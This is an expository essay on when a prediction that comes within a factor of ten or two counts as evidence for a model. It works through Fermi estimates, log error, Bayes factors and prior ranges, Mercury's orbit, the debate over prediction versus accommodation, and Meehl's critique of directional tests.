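# Order-of-magnitude agreement as evidence for a model

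## What does it mean to be right to within a factor of ten?

An order of magnitude, or decade, is a factor of ten. People make order-of-magnitude estimates when a quantity is hard to measure or when a rough figure will do. Scientists and forecasters also defend approximate models by pointing out that a prediction came within a factor of ten, or of two, of the measured value. Such agreement can be good evidence for the model, but sometimes almost any model would have come as close.

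A Fermi estimate, which takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, breaks an unfamiliar quantity into factors that a person can guess and multiplies the guesses. Sanjoy Mahajan's textbook on estimation, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) distributes, has one for the oil that American cars burn in a year. Mahajan takes 300 million people, one car per person, 20,000 miles per car per year, 30 miles to the gallon and 60 gallons to the barrel:

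300,000,000 × 1 × 20,000 ÷ 30 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3 billion barrels a year

He rounds this to 3 billion. *Increasing fuel efficiency leads to decreasing gasoline consumption* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, puts motor gasoline consumption at 8.9 million barrels a day in 2025, or 3.25 billion for the year. His estimate, which relies on five guesses, including one based on the look of asphalt barrels by the roadside, is 8% lower.

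The barrel guess was wrong. An oil barrel holds 42 gallons, not 60, as Mahajan himself mentions and EIA's *How much gasoline does the United States consume?* (2024) confirms. Correcting the guess makes the estimate worse, raising it to 4.8 billion barrels, which is 47% too high. Together, the other four guesses must make the estimate too high, and the oversized barrel offset that. Errors that cancel like this are common in rough estimates. Mahajan's earlier course notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008), reach the same 3 billion with 25 miles to the gallon, a 40-gallon barrel and half as many miles driven, so the total can't show which driving distance is right.

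### Measuring the miss

The log error of a prediction is the base-10 logarithm of prediction divided by measurement. A prediction ten times too high has a log error of 1, one ten times too low has −1, and one off by a factor of two has about +0.3 or −0.3. The gasoline estimate has a log error of −0.03, or +0.17 with the correct barrel size. Mahajan then doubles the estimate to cover all other uses of oil, which gives 6 billion barrels. The EIA reports 7.52 billion for 2025, so the log error is −0.10.

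*Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), a study of how accurately people read charts with very large value ranges, used this measure because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Percentage error does not, since an estimate ten times too high is off by 900%, while one ten times too low is off by only 90%. A forecaster who answered zero to every question would never be off by more than 100%. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis found that businesses that choose forecasting methods by mean absolute percentage error, the most common measure, systematically end up with methods that predict too low. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of model performance based on the log accuracy ratio*, based replacements on the logarithm of the same ratio and tried them on data from the Earth's radiation belts.

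The tolerance is the factor within which a prediction counts as a match. NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* estimates that 150 piano tuners work in Chicago and describes the answer as "certainly well within a factor of, say, 10". A factor of ten allows a true count anywhere from 15 to 1,500, a hundredfold range. NASA gives no actual count to check the estimate against. "The same order of magnitude" is a vaguer standard. If it means the same power of ten, then 9.9 million agrees with 1.1 million but not with 10.1 million.

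Partial credit is one way to avoid a sharp cutoff at a factor of ten. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), a set of Fermi problems for AI systems, adapts the marking scheme of student science olympiads. An answer loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, so one that is off by a factor of two loses a tenth of a point, and one that is off by a factor of a thousand scores zero.

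The choice of tolerance alone can decide whether an estimate counts as correct. At the first nuclear test in 1945, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed, saw them shift about two and a half metres, and estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT. Radiochemical analysis put the yield at about 21,000 tons, and a later re-analysis at 24,800. Fermi's estimate is well within a factor of ten of these figures but just outside a factor of two. The comparison slightly understates his accuracy, since the radiochemical figure includes heat and nuclear radiation, which do not contribute to the blast.

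How strongly a match within a factor of ten supports a model also depends on the prior range, the span of values thought possible before the measurement, apart from the model under test. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the German word *Spielraum*, "room to move", for this range. In the 2008 notes, Mahajan says that before splitting up the problem of estimating American oil imports, he was 95% confident that the answer lay between a million and a trillion barrels a year. That range spans six factors of ten, and a tolerance of a factor of ten either way covers two of them. But the range is surely too wide. Shared among 300 million people, a million barrels a year is a seventh of a gallon per person per year, and a trillion is some 380 gallons per person per day. Nobody who did that division would take either figure seriously, and a prior range that is too wide makes a match look more striking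 than it should.

To earn credit, a model must also beat a baseline, which is a simple rival predictor. For gasoline, the obvious baseline is last year's figure. Consumption in 2025 was 1% below that of 2024, so predicting "the same as last year" missed by 1%, while the five guesses missed by 8%. Solar Forecast Arbiter, an evaluation platform for solar forecasts, includes this comparison in its skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of a reference forecast. A forecast with the same error as its reference gets zero. The gasoline estimate would get a negative score, though it would still help somebody who had no figure for last year.

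### Where ratios mislead

Ratios suit quantities that are always positive and may span several powers of ten. *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (2026) notes that an error of 2 kilograms in body weight may be irrelevant to the dose of a medicine for an 80-kilogram man, but for a 4-kilogram newborn it would be half the body weight. The same reasoning applies to picking a best guess from a range. Mahajan, unsure whether the United States has 3 people per square mile or 300, takes the geometric mean, 30, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Multiplied by his estimate of the area, that gives a population of about 200 million, against a true figure of roughly 300 million. The ordinary average, about 150 per square mile, would have given 900 million.

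Measuring error as a ratio makes sense only for quantities that have a meaningful zero and whose values stay well away from it. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) recommends logarithmic scoring for positive quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, and warns that it breaks down for anything that might be zero or negative. It also works poorly for guessing the year of a twentieth-century event. Someone who answers 1999 for an event of 1901 is off by 98 years but has a log error of only 0.02.

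Percentages have a ceiling as well as a floor, so the log error can depend on how a prediction is stated. If an engineer predicts that a part will fail 0.1% of the time and it fails 1% of the time, the log error is −1. If the same prediction is stated as a success rate, 99.9% against a measured 99%, the log error is only 0.004. A tolerance of a factor of ten also makes no sense in the middle of the scale, because around 50% it runs from 5% to an impossible 500%.

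Unlike probabilities, odds have no upper limit. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 99% is 99 to 1 and 99.9% is 999 to 1. The difference between the predicted and measured log odds (the logarithm of the odds) is the same size whether an engineer counts failures or successes.

| Prediction | Measurement | Log error | Difference in log odds |
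|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% fail | 1% fail | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 99.9% succeed | 99% succeed | +0.004 | +1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | +1.00 | +1.28 |

Log odds do not help when the measured rate is zero, as it is after a thousand trials with no failures, because neither the logarithm nor the log odds of zero is finite.

### How the errors of several factors combine

When factors multiply, their log errors add. If the guesses err independently, and are as likely to be high as low, some of the errors cancel. The spread of the total then grows with the square root of the number of factors: n factors, each with a log error of standard deviation s, give a total with standard deviation s√n. (The standard deviation is a measure of typical error; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of errors are smaller.)

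If an estimate is the product of five factors, each good to within a factor of two about two-thirds of the time, then s is 0.30. The log error of the product has a standard deviation of 0.30 × √5 = 0.67, which corresponds to a factor of 4.7. The product would be off by a factor of 32 if all five guesses were off by a factor of two in the same direction. If the log errors follow a bell curve, the estimate lands within a factor of ten about 86% of the time. With ten such factors, the typical error grows to a factor of nine and that chance drops to about 70%.

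When the factors differ in reliability, the squares of their standard deviations add. Mahajan estimates the land area of the United Kingdom by treating the country as a rectangle, 800 kilometres high give or take a factor of 1.2 and 310 kilometres wide give or take a factor of 1.3. The product is about 250,000 square kilometres, give or take a factor of 1.37. The true area is 243,610 square kilometres. He puts the chance of coming that close at 7%, so by his reckoning the method is reliable only to within a factor of about 1.4, and the closer match was luck.

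The 2008 notes use a toy model to argue for splitting a problem into factors, but the gain in accuracy comes entirely from assuming that the errors in the factors are independent. In the model, a person who guesses a number directly gets the exponent wrong by a third. For a true value of 10¹², that means guessing 10⁸ or 10¹⁶, an error of four decades (factors of ten). If the number is split into 16 equal factors, each guess is off by only a quarter of a decade, and independent errors of that size give a typical total error of 0.25 × √16, or one decade. The notes show four random trials and describe the results as mostly within a factor of ten, although two of the four miss by a decade and a half. Over many trials, about 79% would fall within a factor of ten. But if all 16 errors were in the same direction, they would add up to four decades, the same error as the single guess.

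Errors in the factors of an estimate often do not cancel. Five factors that are each guessed 25% too high give a product about three times the true value, and more factors with the same bias make the error larger. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 language models answering Fermi questions shared a bias, with every model overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. Pooling the models did not reduce their average bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. The study pooled many estimators on one question rather than multiplying many factors in one estimate, but in both cases the assumption that errors are independent fails.

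### What a match might support

A theory is a general account of how some part of the world works. A model applies it to a particular case with added assumptions, and an approximate predictor is a formula or procedure that people use for its output, whether or not the assumptions are true. An example in Mahajan's textbook shows the difference. The theory is that molecules in air wander at random as they collide. The model is a room three metres long in which scent spreads only by that wandering. The predictor is the square of the room's length divided by a diffusion constant, which gives about four months for perfume to cross the room. In reality someone across the room smells it after perhaps a minute, so the log error is above 5. Physicists don't reject the theory because of this error, since the fault lies in the model, which left out the air currents that carry the scent.

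Success needs the same care in deciding what gets the credit. A modest claim is that the predictor is useful for a particular purpose. If a shop selling piano-tuning tools needs 10,000 customers in Chicago, an estimate of 150 tuners is enough to rule it out, even if the estimate is ten times too low. If the shop needs only 500, an error that large could change the decision. A predictor can also be useful despite scoring badly. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of isolated thunderstorms that gets the region right but the exact locations wrong. The forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it might be very valuable.

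A stronger claim is that the model has the right direction and scale, meaning that it is correct about what raises or lowers the quantity and roughly how large the quantity is. The gasoline estimate was within 8% of the actual level, but its formula gets the direction of the 2025 change wrong. Because it fixes fuel economy at 30 miles per gallon, it predicts that gasoline use rises whenever driving does. In 2025, Americans drove 1.2% more miles but used 1% less gasoline, which EIA attributes to more efficient vehicles.

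The most ambitious claim is that the quantity arises in the way the model describes. Cars do burn gasoline by the mile, but people know that from how engines work, and the 8% figure adds very little evidence for it. The rectangle came within 3% of the area of the United Kingdom, even though the country is not a rectangle.

The Bayes factor measures how far a match favours any of these claims over a stated rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Soon after moving to England, Mahajan was unsure of his own telephone number, so he picked up the phone, dialled his best guess and got a busy signal. If the guess was right, a busy signal was certain. If it was wrong, he was ringing a stranger, whose line he reckoned would be busy about 5% of the time. The Bayes factor was therefore 1/0.05, or 20, which raised the odds that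 his guess was right from even to 20 to 1. If he had instead suspected a faulty line that gave a busy signal whatever he dialled, the Bayes factor against that rival would have been 1, and the call would not have favoured his guess over it. A rough match likewise favours a model only to the extent that the match was improbable under the rival.

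## How much evidence does a rough match provide?

To calculate the Bayes factor for a rough match, let p be the probability that the measurement falls within the tolerance if the model is true. The simplest rival includes no theory of the quantity and gives each of the D decades in a prior range the same probability of containing the value.

If the model predicts a value M and the tolerance is a factor of k, the window for a match runs from M/k to M × k. On a logarithmic scale it is 2 log₁₀ k decades wide, which comes to two decades for a factor of ten and 0.6 for a factor of two. If the whole window lies inside the prior range, the chance of a match under the rival is the width of the window divided by the width of the range, or 2 log₁₀ k / D. Dividing p by this chance gives the Bayes factor:

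Bayes factor = pD / (2 log₁₀ k)

Take a model that, if true, has a 90% chance of coming within a factor of ten, and a quantity that could have been anywhere in a range of 12 decades. Under the rival a match has one chance in six, so the Bayes factor is 0.9 × 12 / 2 = 5.4. A person who began with even odds would now think the model 84% likely. If people already knew the quantity to within 2.5 decades, a match would happen 80% of the time under the rival. The Bayes factor would be about 1.1, which moves even odds only to 53%. With 12 decades and a tolerance of a factor of two, it rises to about 18, as long as the model still has a 90% chance of coming that close. (That chance is much harder to judge when the model's approximations have errors of unknown size.)

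| Prior range (decades) | Tolerance | Chance of a match under the rival | Bayes factor for a match | Bayes factor for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 17% | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 80% | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 2 | 5% | 18 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 24% | 3.7 | 0.13 |

A miss, shown in the last column, matters as much as a match. In the first case, a miss has a 10% chance if the model is true and an 83% chance under the rival, so its Bayes factor is 0.1/0.83, or 0.12. That lowers a 50% probability to 11%. A miss therefore divides the odds by more than eight, while a match multiplies them by only 5.4. Two independent matches and two independent misses together count against the model, but a forecaster who publicises only the matches makes the evidence appear to favour it.

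The formula fails near the edges of the prior range. A prediction at the end of the 12 decades has half its window outside the range, so a match is half as likely under the rival and the Bayes factor doubles to 10.8. If the window covers the whole range, a match is certain under the rival, so the Bayes factor is p, or 0.9, and the match counts slightly against the model.

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys published the core of this result decades ago. He compared a law that predicts data in a narrow interval with a rival that allows a much wider one, as the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles explains. If the data fall in the narrow interval, the Bayes factor for the law is the width of the wide interval divided by the width of the narrow one. In the blog's example, somebody secretly rolls either a six-sided or a 60-sided die and reports a five. The chance of a five is 1/6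 with the first die and 1/60 with the second, so the report favours the six-sided die by 10 to 1. The rough-match formula is the same ratio on a logarithmic scale, with p added for models that sometimes miss. Meehl later built a comparison of tolerance with *Spielraum* into a numerical index for theories.

Jeffreys also proposed verbal labels for Bayes factors. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives a version in which a value from 1 to 3 is anecdotal evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and 10 to 30 is strong. By those labels, a match within a factor of ten is moderate evidence when the range is 12 decades and anecdotal when it is 2.5 decades.

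### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is a real case with a much sharper match. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward by 5,599 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). By the 1920s astronomers could explain all but about 43 of these. Defenders of Newton's law of gravity had proposed an unseen planet, rings of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun and a small change to the law itself. Each idea had a number that its supporters could adjust to fit the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, gave 42.9 arcseconds with nothing to adjust.

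In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992), Jefferys and Berger compared relativity with an adjustable version of Newton's theory. They took their measurement from a 1921 paper in which the astronomer Charles Lane Poor argued against relativity. Poor gave the unexplained shift as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds, and Jefferys and Berger interpreted the ± 1.4 as a standard deviation of 2.0. If relativity is true, the measurement comes from a bell curve centred on 42.9 with that standard deviation, and the height of the curve at 41.6 is 0.16.

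Jefferys and Berger gave the adjustable theory's extra shift a bell-curve prior centred on zero, since large departures from a well-established theory are less plausible than small ones. They set the standard deviation at 50 arcseconds because anything that moved Mercury's perihelion by as much as 100 arcseconds would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Measurement error raises the standard deviation to 50.04, and the curve's height at the measured value of 41.6 is 0.0056. Dividing relativity's height there, 0.16, by this gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favour of relativity. Both theories are consistent with the measurement, so nearly all of the difference comes from the wide spread of values that the adjustable theory allows.

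The width of 50 is open to challenge, so they repeated the calculation for every possible width. The Bayes factor never fell below 27.76. They then replaced the bell curve with any prior that is symmetric about zero and declines on either side, and the Bayes factor still favored relativity by at least 15 to 1. That result depends on the conditions placed on the prior. A bell-shaped prior that allowed only forward shifts would be twice as high at 41.6, which would halve the original Bayes factor to about 14. If somebody set the adjustable number to 41.6 after seeing the data and treated it as a prediction, the Bayes factor would be 0.8, slightly favoring the adjusted theory.

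Most of relativity's advantage would have disappeared if its prediction had been rough. If the theory had implied only a forward shift within a factor of ten of 42.9 arcseconds (about 4.3 to 429), the Bayes factor would have been at most 2.1, because the adjustable theory gives a 47% chance of a shift in that range. Predicting only that the shift was forward would have given a Bayes factor of 2, so the factor-of-ten estimate would have added almost no evidence beyond the direction.

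*Embracing undecidability* (2020) calculates odds of 10⁴⁴⁵ in favour of relativity over Newton's unadjusted theory from Mercury alone, assuming that measurement errors follow a bell curve. The odds fall to 10¹² with a distribution in which large errors are more common. But Poor was defending rings of matter, so 28.6 is the relevant figure for an argument with him.

### Who sets the prior range?

The Bayes factor for a rough match is proportional to D, so doubling the prior range doubles the evidence without any measurement. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, course notes for physicists, derives the same dependence for a theory with one adjustable number. The penalty on the theory is, apart from a constant, the range its author allowed for that number beforehand divided by the range that still fits the data. Harold Jeffreys worried in 1939 that an unlimited range would make this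 penalty infinite.

The course notes reply that nobody is that ignorant. If physicists proposed a fifth force of nature, they could put an upper limit on its strength, because everyone would have noticed a strong one. But people rarely draw the same limits from such knowledge. The notes also consider two people with the same theory who disagree only about the range of its adjustable number. If both ranges include all the values that fit the data, the Bayes factor between them is the ratio of the ranges' widths, and it favors the narrower range. The notes call this reasonable because the person with the narrower range must have had some extra insight, though that person could also have been lucky.

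The Bayes factor depends on how wide a range the prior covers. With Mahajan's original range of six decades for American oil imports, a factor-of-ten match has a Bayes factor of 2.7. A more realistic range of three decades would halve that to 1.35. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) cites Andrew Gelman and his co-authors, who generally advise against choosing models by their Bayes factors because of this sensitivity to the prior.

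A less drastic remedy is to report how wide the prior range must be for the match to reach a given Bayes factor, so that readers can compare that width with their own view of the range. With p = 0.9 and a tolerance of a factor of ten, the Bayes factor reaches 3 only if the range is at least 6.7 decades. To reach 10, where Jeffreys's label changes to "strong", the range must be 22 decades, roughly the span from the width of an atom to the distance between the Sun and Saturn. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about a quantity they are trying to model. With a tolerance of a factor of two, the required widths are only 2.0 and 6.7 decades.

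The even spread, like the width, is open to dispute, because informed people usually find the middle of a range more plausible than the ends. Suppose the rival is instead a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with 95% of its probability inside the 12 decades. For a prediction at the centre, the chance of a match within a factor of ten rises to 26% and the Bayes factor drops from 5.4 to 3.5. For a prediction five decades from the centre, the chance is only 7% and the Bayes factor is 13. The even spread therefore overstates the evidence for a model that predicts what people expected anyway, and understates it for one that correctly predicts something surprising.

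An even spread on an ordinary scale would be a much worse rival. Between one and a trillion, it puts 90% of the probability above 100 billion. A model that correctly predicted a million to within a factor of ten would then have a Bayes factor of about 90,000, but only because the rival was absurd. An even spread on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable default for someone who knows almost nothing about the size of a quantity. When people do know something, a better rival is the spread of estimates they would make without the model.

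### When a rival predicts the same value

So far the comparison has been between the model and a state of ignorance. If the rival is instead another theory that makes the same prediction with the same reliability, the Bayes factor is 1, whatever the tolerance and the prior range. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* states the general rule that data two models predict equally well cannot help choose between them.

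In 1846, for example, astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and found Neptune within 1 degree of the predicted place. If the alternative is that the planet could have been anywhere around the zodiac, the chance of coming that close is 2 in 360, and the Bayes factor is up to 180. The discovery would have equally supported a different law of gravity that predicted the same place. *Bayes in the sky* (2008) argues that the support for Newton depends on the alternative, and that "Newton's theory is false" is too vague to serve as one. That statement gives no probability for finding a planet in any particular place.

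Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, thinks that scientists always reject theories by comparing them with others. On his account, they gave up Newton's theory because relativity made the observed shift in Mercury's orbit probable, while Newton's theory combined with an unseen planet did not, once searches for the planet had failed. Newton's theory would not have been rejected just for failing to explain the shift. Adding adjustable parts to a theory usually lowers the probability it gives the data, averaged over all the parts' settings, unless the additions improve its predictions enough to offset this.

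Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that the winner of such a comparison may still be poorly tested. She discusses an example in which one white swan counts as infinitely strong evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black". The sighting refutes the second claim, but it hardly tests whether the share is 90% rather than 30% or 60%. Defenders of Bayes factors can reply that the comparison should include more rivals, though this helps only with rivals that somebody has thought of.

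The same problem affects rough matches. Suppose a person gives equal probability to a model, to the 12-decade state of ignorance, and to a second theory that also has a 90% chance of producing the match. After the match, the model and the second theory each have a probability of 46%, and ignorance has 8%. The match still favors the model over ignorance by 5.4 to 1, as before, but the model is more likely to be wrong than right. This should be common with factor-of-ten tolerances, because theories that differ in nearly every other way can still predict the same power of ten.

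### Choosing the tolerance after the result

In the 12-decade case, tightening the tolerance from a factor of ten to a factor of two more than tripled the Bayes factor. This gives modellers an incentive to choose the tolerance after seeing the result, which can overstate the evidence. For example, a modeller who would have accepted a factor of ten finds that the prediction was off by a factor of 1.9 and reports a match to within a factor of two. Putting k = 2 and p = 0.9 into the formula gives 18, but nobody had reason to expect that accuracy 90% of the time. If the model's log errors follow a bell curve with 90% of them inside a factor of ten, only 38% are inside a factor of two, and the correct Bayes factor is 7.6.

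Widening the tolerance after seeing the result can also overstate the evidence. If the prediction is off by a factor of 30, the result counts against the model, because an error that large is so unusual for a model of the stated accuracy that the true Bayes factor is about 0.4. But the modeller can describe the same prediction as right to within two orders of magnitude, and k = 100 with p = 0.9 gives a Bayes factor of 2.7, which favours the model.

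Both tricks stop working if the calculation uses the actual error, as Jefferys and Berger's did. The Bayes factor is then the height of the model's curve at the measured value divided by the height of the rival's. For the same model and 12 decades, an exact match gives 7.9, an error of a factor of two gives 7.0, a factor of five gives 4.1 and a factor of ten gives 2.0. Beyond a factor of about 17, the measurement favours the rival. A fixed tolerance of a factor of ten gives every result inside it a Bayes factor of 5.4, so it overstates the evidence from results near the edge, even when the modeller chose the tolerance honestly.

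Changing the model after seeing the result is harder to deal with. If a model has six versions whose predictions are two decades apart, their factor-of-ten windows together cover all 12 decades. Whatever the measurement is, one version will match it and have a Bayes factor of 5.4 over ignorance. Mayo compares this kind of search to a Texas marksman who circles a cluster of bullet holes and claims to have been aiming there. Her own example is a medical researcher who finds no benefit from a treatment and then searches subgroups of patients until one seems to have improved.

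van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, defend Bayes factors as a way to reward risky, specific predictions. They accept that a Bayes factor depends only on how probable the data are under the two hypotheses, so the search leaves it unchanged. For Mayo, that is the flaw. A method that was certain to find a match has not tested anything, and a large Bayes factor should not hide this. One Bayesian answer is that a hypothesis chosen by searching deserves a low prior probability. Mayo replies that the search does not make the hypothesis less believable; it makes the test less able to reveal an error.

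In the six-version case, the Bayesian answer does give the right result. Suppose that ignorance and the family of models each start at 50%, with the family's share divided equally among its versions. If a version that misses is equally likely to do so in any of the other five windows, the match raises the probability of the successful version from 8% to 45%. The combined probability of the other five falls from 42% to 5%, so the family stays at 50%. The match helps to choose between versions but provides no evidence for the approach they share. However, readers can do this calculation only if they know about all six versions, and a modeller who reports only the successful one has kept that from them. Mayo's complaint therefore has the most force where reporting is poor.

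### Does a prediction count for more if it came first?

Le Verrier reported the problem with Mercury's orbit in 1859. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Einstein knew the size of the unexplained shift by 1913, two years before he presented his theory. Philosophers call a fit to data already known accommodation, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

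The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a known one. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that the support comes from those reasons. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

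Patrick Maher made the best-known modern case for prediction with a thought experiment about coins. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results and forecasts the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's forecast more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰, so that person very probably has some reliable method. Marc Lange replied by changing the story so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The two forecasts then seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern that connects the tosses. In his view, the advance prediction mattered in the first version only because it suggested a connection that nobody could see.

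John Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that whether data support a theory depends on whether the theorist needed them to fix an adjustable number, and that the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in itself. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bands of light and dark it makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support that wavelength for anybody who already accepts the wave theory, but they are not evidence for the wave theory itself. Mercury's orbit does support relativity by this standard, because the theory had no adjustable number for Einstein to set.

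The data used to build a hypothesis sometimes support it strongly. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white ones, putting each back, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion in the draws. The hypothesis was made to fit the draws, and the draws strongly support it. Mayo gives an even simpler case, the average test score of a class calculated from the students' scores. If data could never count as evidence for a hypothesis built to fit them, we would have to reject both conclusions.

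In Bayesian theory, old evidence can confirm a new theory if the calculation uses the probabilities people would have had without the data. Howson gave this answer to the objection that data already certain have probability 1, so learning them cannot change the probability of any theory. Jefferys and Berger took this approach when they chose a prior for the adjustable theory without using the measured shift.

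Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, show when the order does matter, using a hypothetical murder trial based on a real case. The defendant says he saw "a huge Samoan guy" commit the murder. DNA from the scene has a profile that is far more common among Samoans than in most populations. Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty defendant would have a 5% chance of inventing a Samoan killer if he had not heard about the DNA, and would be certain to do so if he had. In either case, an innocent man who saw a Samoan do it would say so. The defendant's statement therefore has a Bayes factor of 20 for his story over his guilt if he had not heard about the DNA, and of 1 if he had. The percentages are Mortera and Thompson's judgements, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

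The same correction applies to the rough-match formula. Its denominator is the chance that a model with no merit would match by luck alone. When the modeller already knows the answer, the denominator should instead be the chance that such a model would end up matching after all the modeller's choices. If that chance is 80%, a model with p = 0.9 has a Bayes factor of 1.1, however wide the prior range was. Fermi estimates are especially prone to this problem. A modeller who knew the answer could reach it from almost anywhere in a three-decade range around it by moving each of five guesses by no more than a factor of two, perhaps without noticing.

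Advance prediction is therefore useful mainly as a sign that the author did not adjust the model to fit. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar conclusion about fitting curves to noisy data, where the danger is overfitting, or matching the random errors as well as the underlying pattern. If readers can inspect two models and score each for accuracy and simplicity, it makes no difference which one came before the data, but if they can't, successful predictions are evidence that the author did not overfit. Readers of a rough estimate can check its arithmetic, but they seldom know which guesses the author tried and abandoned.

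Prediction has its own risks. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodated data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated, since a prediction gives the people who collect the data a result to aim for. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds that prediction has no general advantage once its problems are taken into account. One problem is that many scientists compete to make successful predictions, so some will succeed without being right. If 50 people with worthless models each publish a prediction of a different quantity in advance, and each quantity has a 12-decade range, about eight predictions will still come within a factor of ten.

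## Does a rough match support the mechanism, or only the direction and the scale?

A model can be right about direction and scale but wrong about the mechanism, so a match can support one part of the model without supporting the rest. The Bayes factors so far don't reflect this, because they were calculated for the model as a single claim that is either true or false.

### Getting the direction right

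A directional prediction is that a quantity will rise or fall, or that one thing will exceed another, without specifying by how much. Psychologists often test theories by predicting that one group will score higher than another, then checking whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning that a difference so large would be unlikely if the groups were really the same.

Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that such tests are far too easy to pass, because in psychology nearly everything is related to nearly everything else. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 assorted variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Of the possible pairs of variables, 91% had a statistically significant relationship. The hypothesis of no difference is therefore almost always false,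 and a large enough sample will show this.

Meehl then imagined two urns, one holding every possible theory in some branch of psychology and the other every possible experiment. If somebody draws one of each at random, the theory has no bearing on the experiment. But the groups in the experiment almost certainly differ, so with enough data, a theory that picks a direction blindly will pass half its tests. Meehl expected real theories to do a little better, since even his grandmother's ideas about psychology had some truth in them.

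To see how sample size matters, suppose two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The researcher uses a one-sided test, which a theory would pass 5% of the time if there were no difference. A true theory always predicts the right direction, and a worthless one does so half the time.

| People per group | True theory passes | Worthless theory passes | Bayes factor, true against worthless | Bayes factor, true against no difference |
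|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 36% | 2.0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 20 |

A worthless theory passes more often in a large sample, but so does a true one, and the ratio of their pass rates levels off at 2. By the Bayes factor, then, Meehl was not quite right to conclude that success becomes weaker evidence as experiments become more precise. Psychologists might overrate these results because the evidence against a difference of exactly zero keeps growing, as the last column shows, even though hardly anyone believed the difference was exactly zero to begin with.

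In physics, better measurements usually make a test harder to pass. A worthless theory that predicts a value on a scale from 0 to 100 has about a 10% chance of agreeing with a measurement accurate to within 5 either way, but only about a 1% chance if the measurement is accurate to within 0.5. The largest possible Bayes factor for a match therefore rises from 10 to 100.

Directional tests work better when the direction is most of what people want to know. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, gives the example of a farmer who wants to know whether potash increases the corn harvest. If randomly chosen plots with potash yield more than plots without it, there is hardly any explanation except the potash. A theory of personality includes much more than the prediction that introverts will score higher on a test, and Meehl thought a group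 of graduate students could come up with a dozen other explanations for a typical finding in a morning.

### Many directions at once

Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, blames the weak support on directional predictions rather than on significance tests. Building on proposals by Lykken and Kukla, he recommends deriving many directional predictions from a theory. A typical study allows several, and a worthless theory is unlikely to get all or most of them right.

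The arithmetic supports him if the predictions are independent. If a true theory gets each direction right 95% of the time and a worthless one 50% of the time, each success has a Bayes factor of 1.9. Ten successes out of ten give a Bayes factor of 613. Even three out of three give 6.9, more than the 5.4 from a factor-of-ten match when the prior range spans 12 decades.

However, succeeding in most tests is much weaker evidence than succeeding in all of them. Nine successes out of ten give a Bayes factor of 32, eight give 1.7, and seven give 0.09, or 11 to 1 against the theory. This fits Meehl's view that a record of seven successes and three failures is close to worthless, although he had other reasons, including the doubtful assumptions behind each test. A theory that claimed to be right only 80% of the time would do better on the same record, with a Bayes factor of 1.7.

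Independence is the harder condition to meet. Social class is related to school marks, vocabulary and choice of career, for example, so a worthless theory whose predictions happened to favour the children of richer parents could get all three directions right. Ten successes that share a cause may be little more evidence than one. Successes are also weaker evidence if common sense could have predicted them. If somebody with no theory could guess each direction correctly 70% of the time, the Bayes factor for ten successes would fall from 613 to 21.

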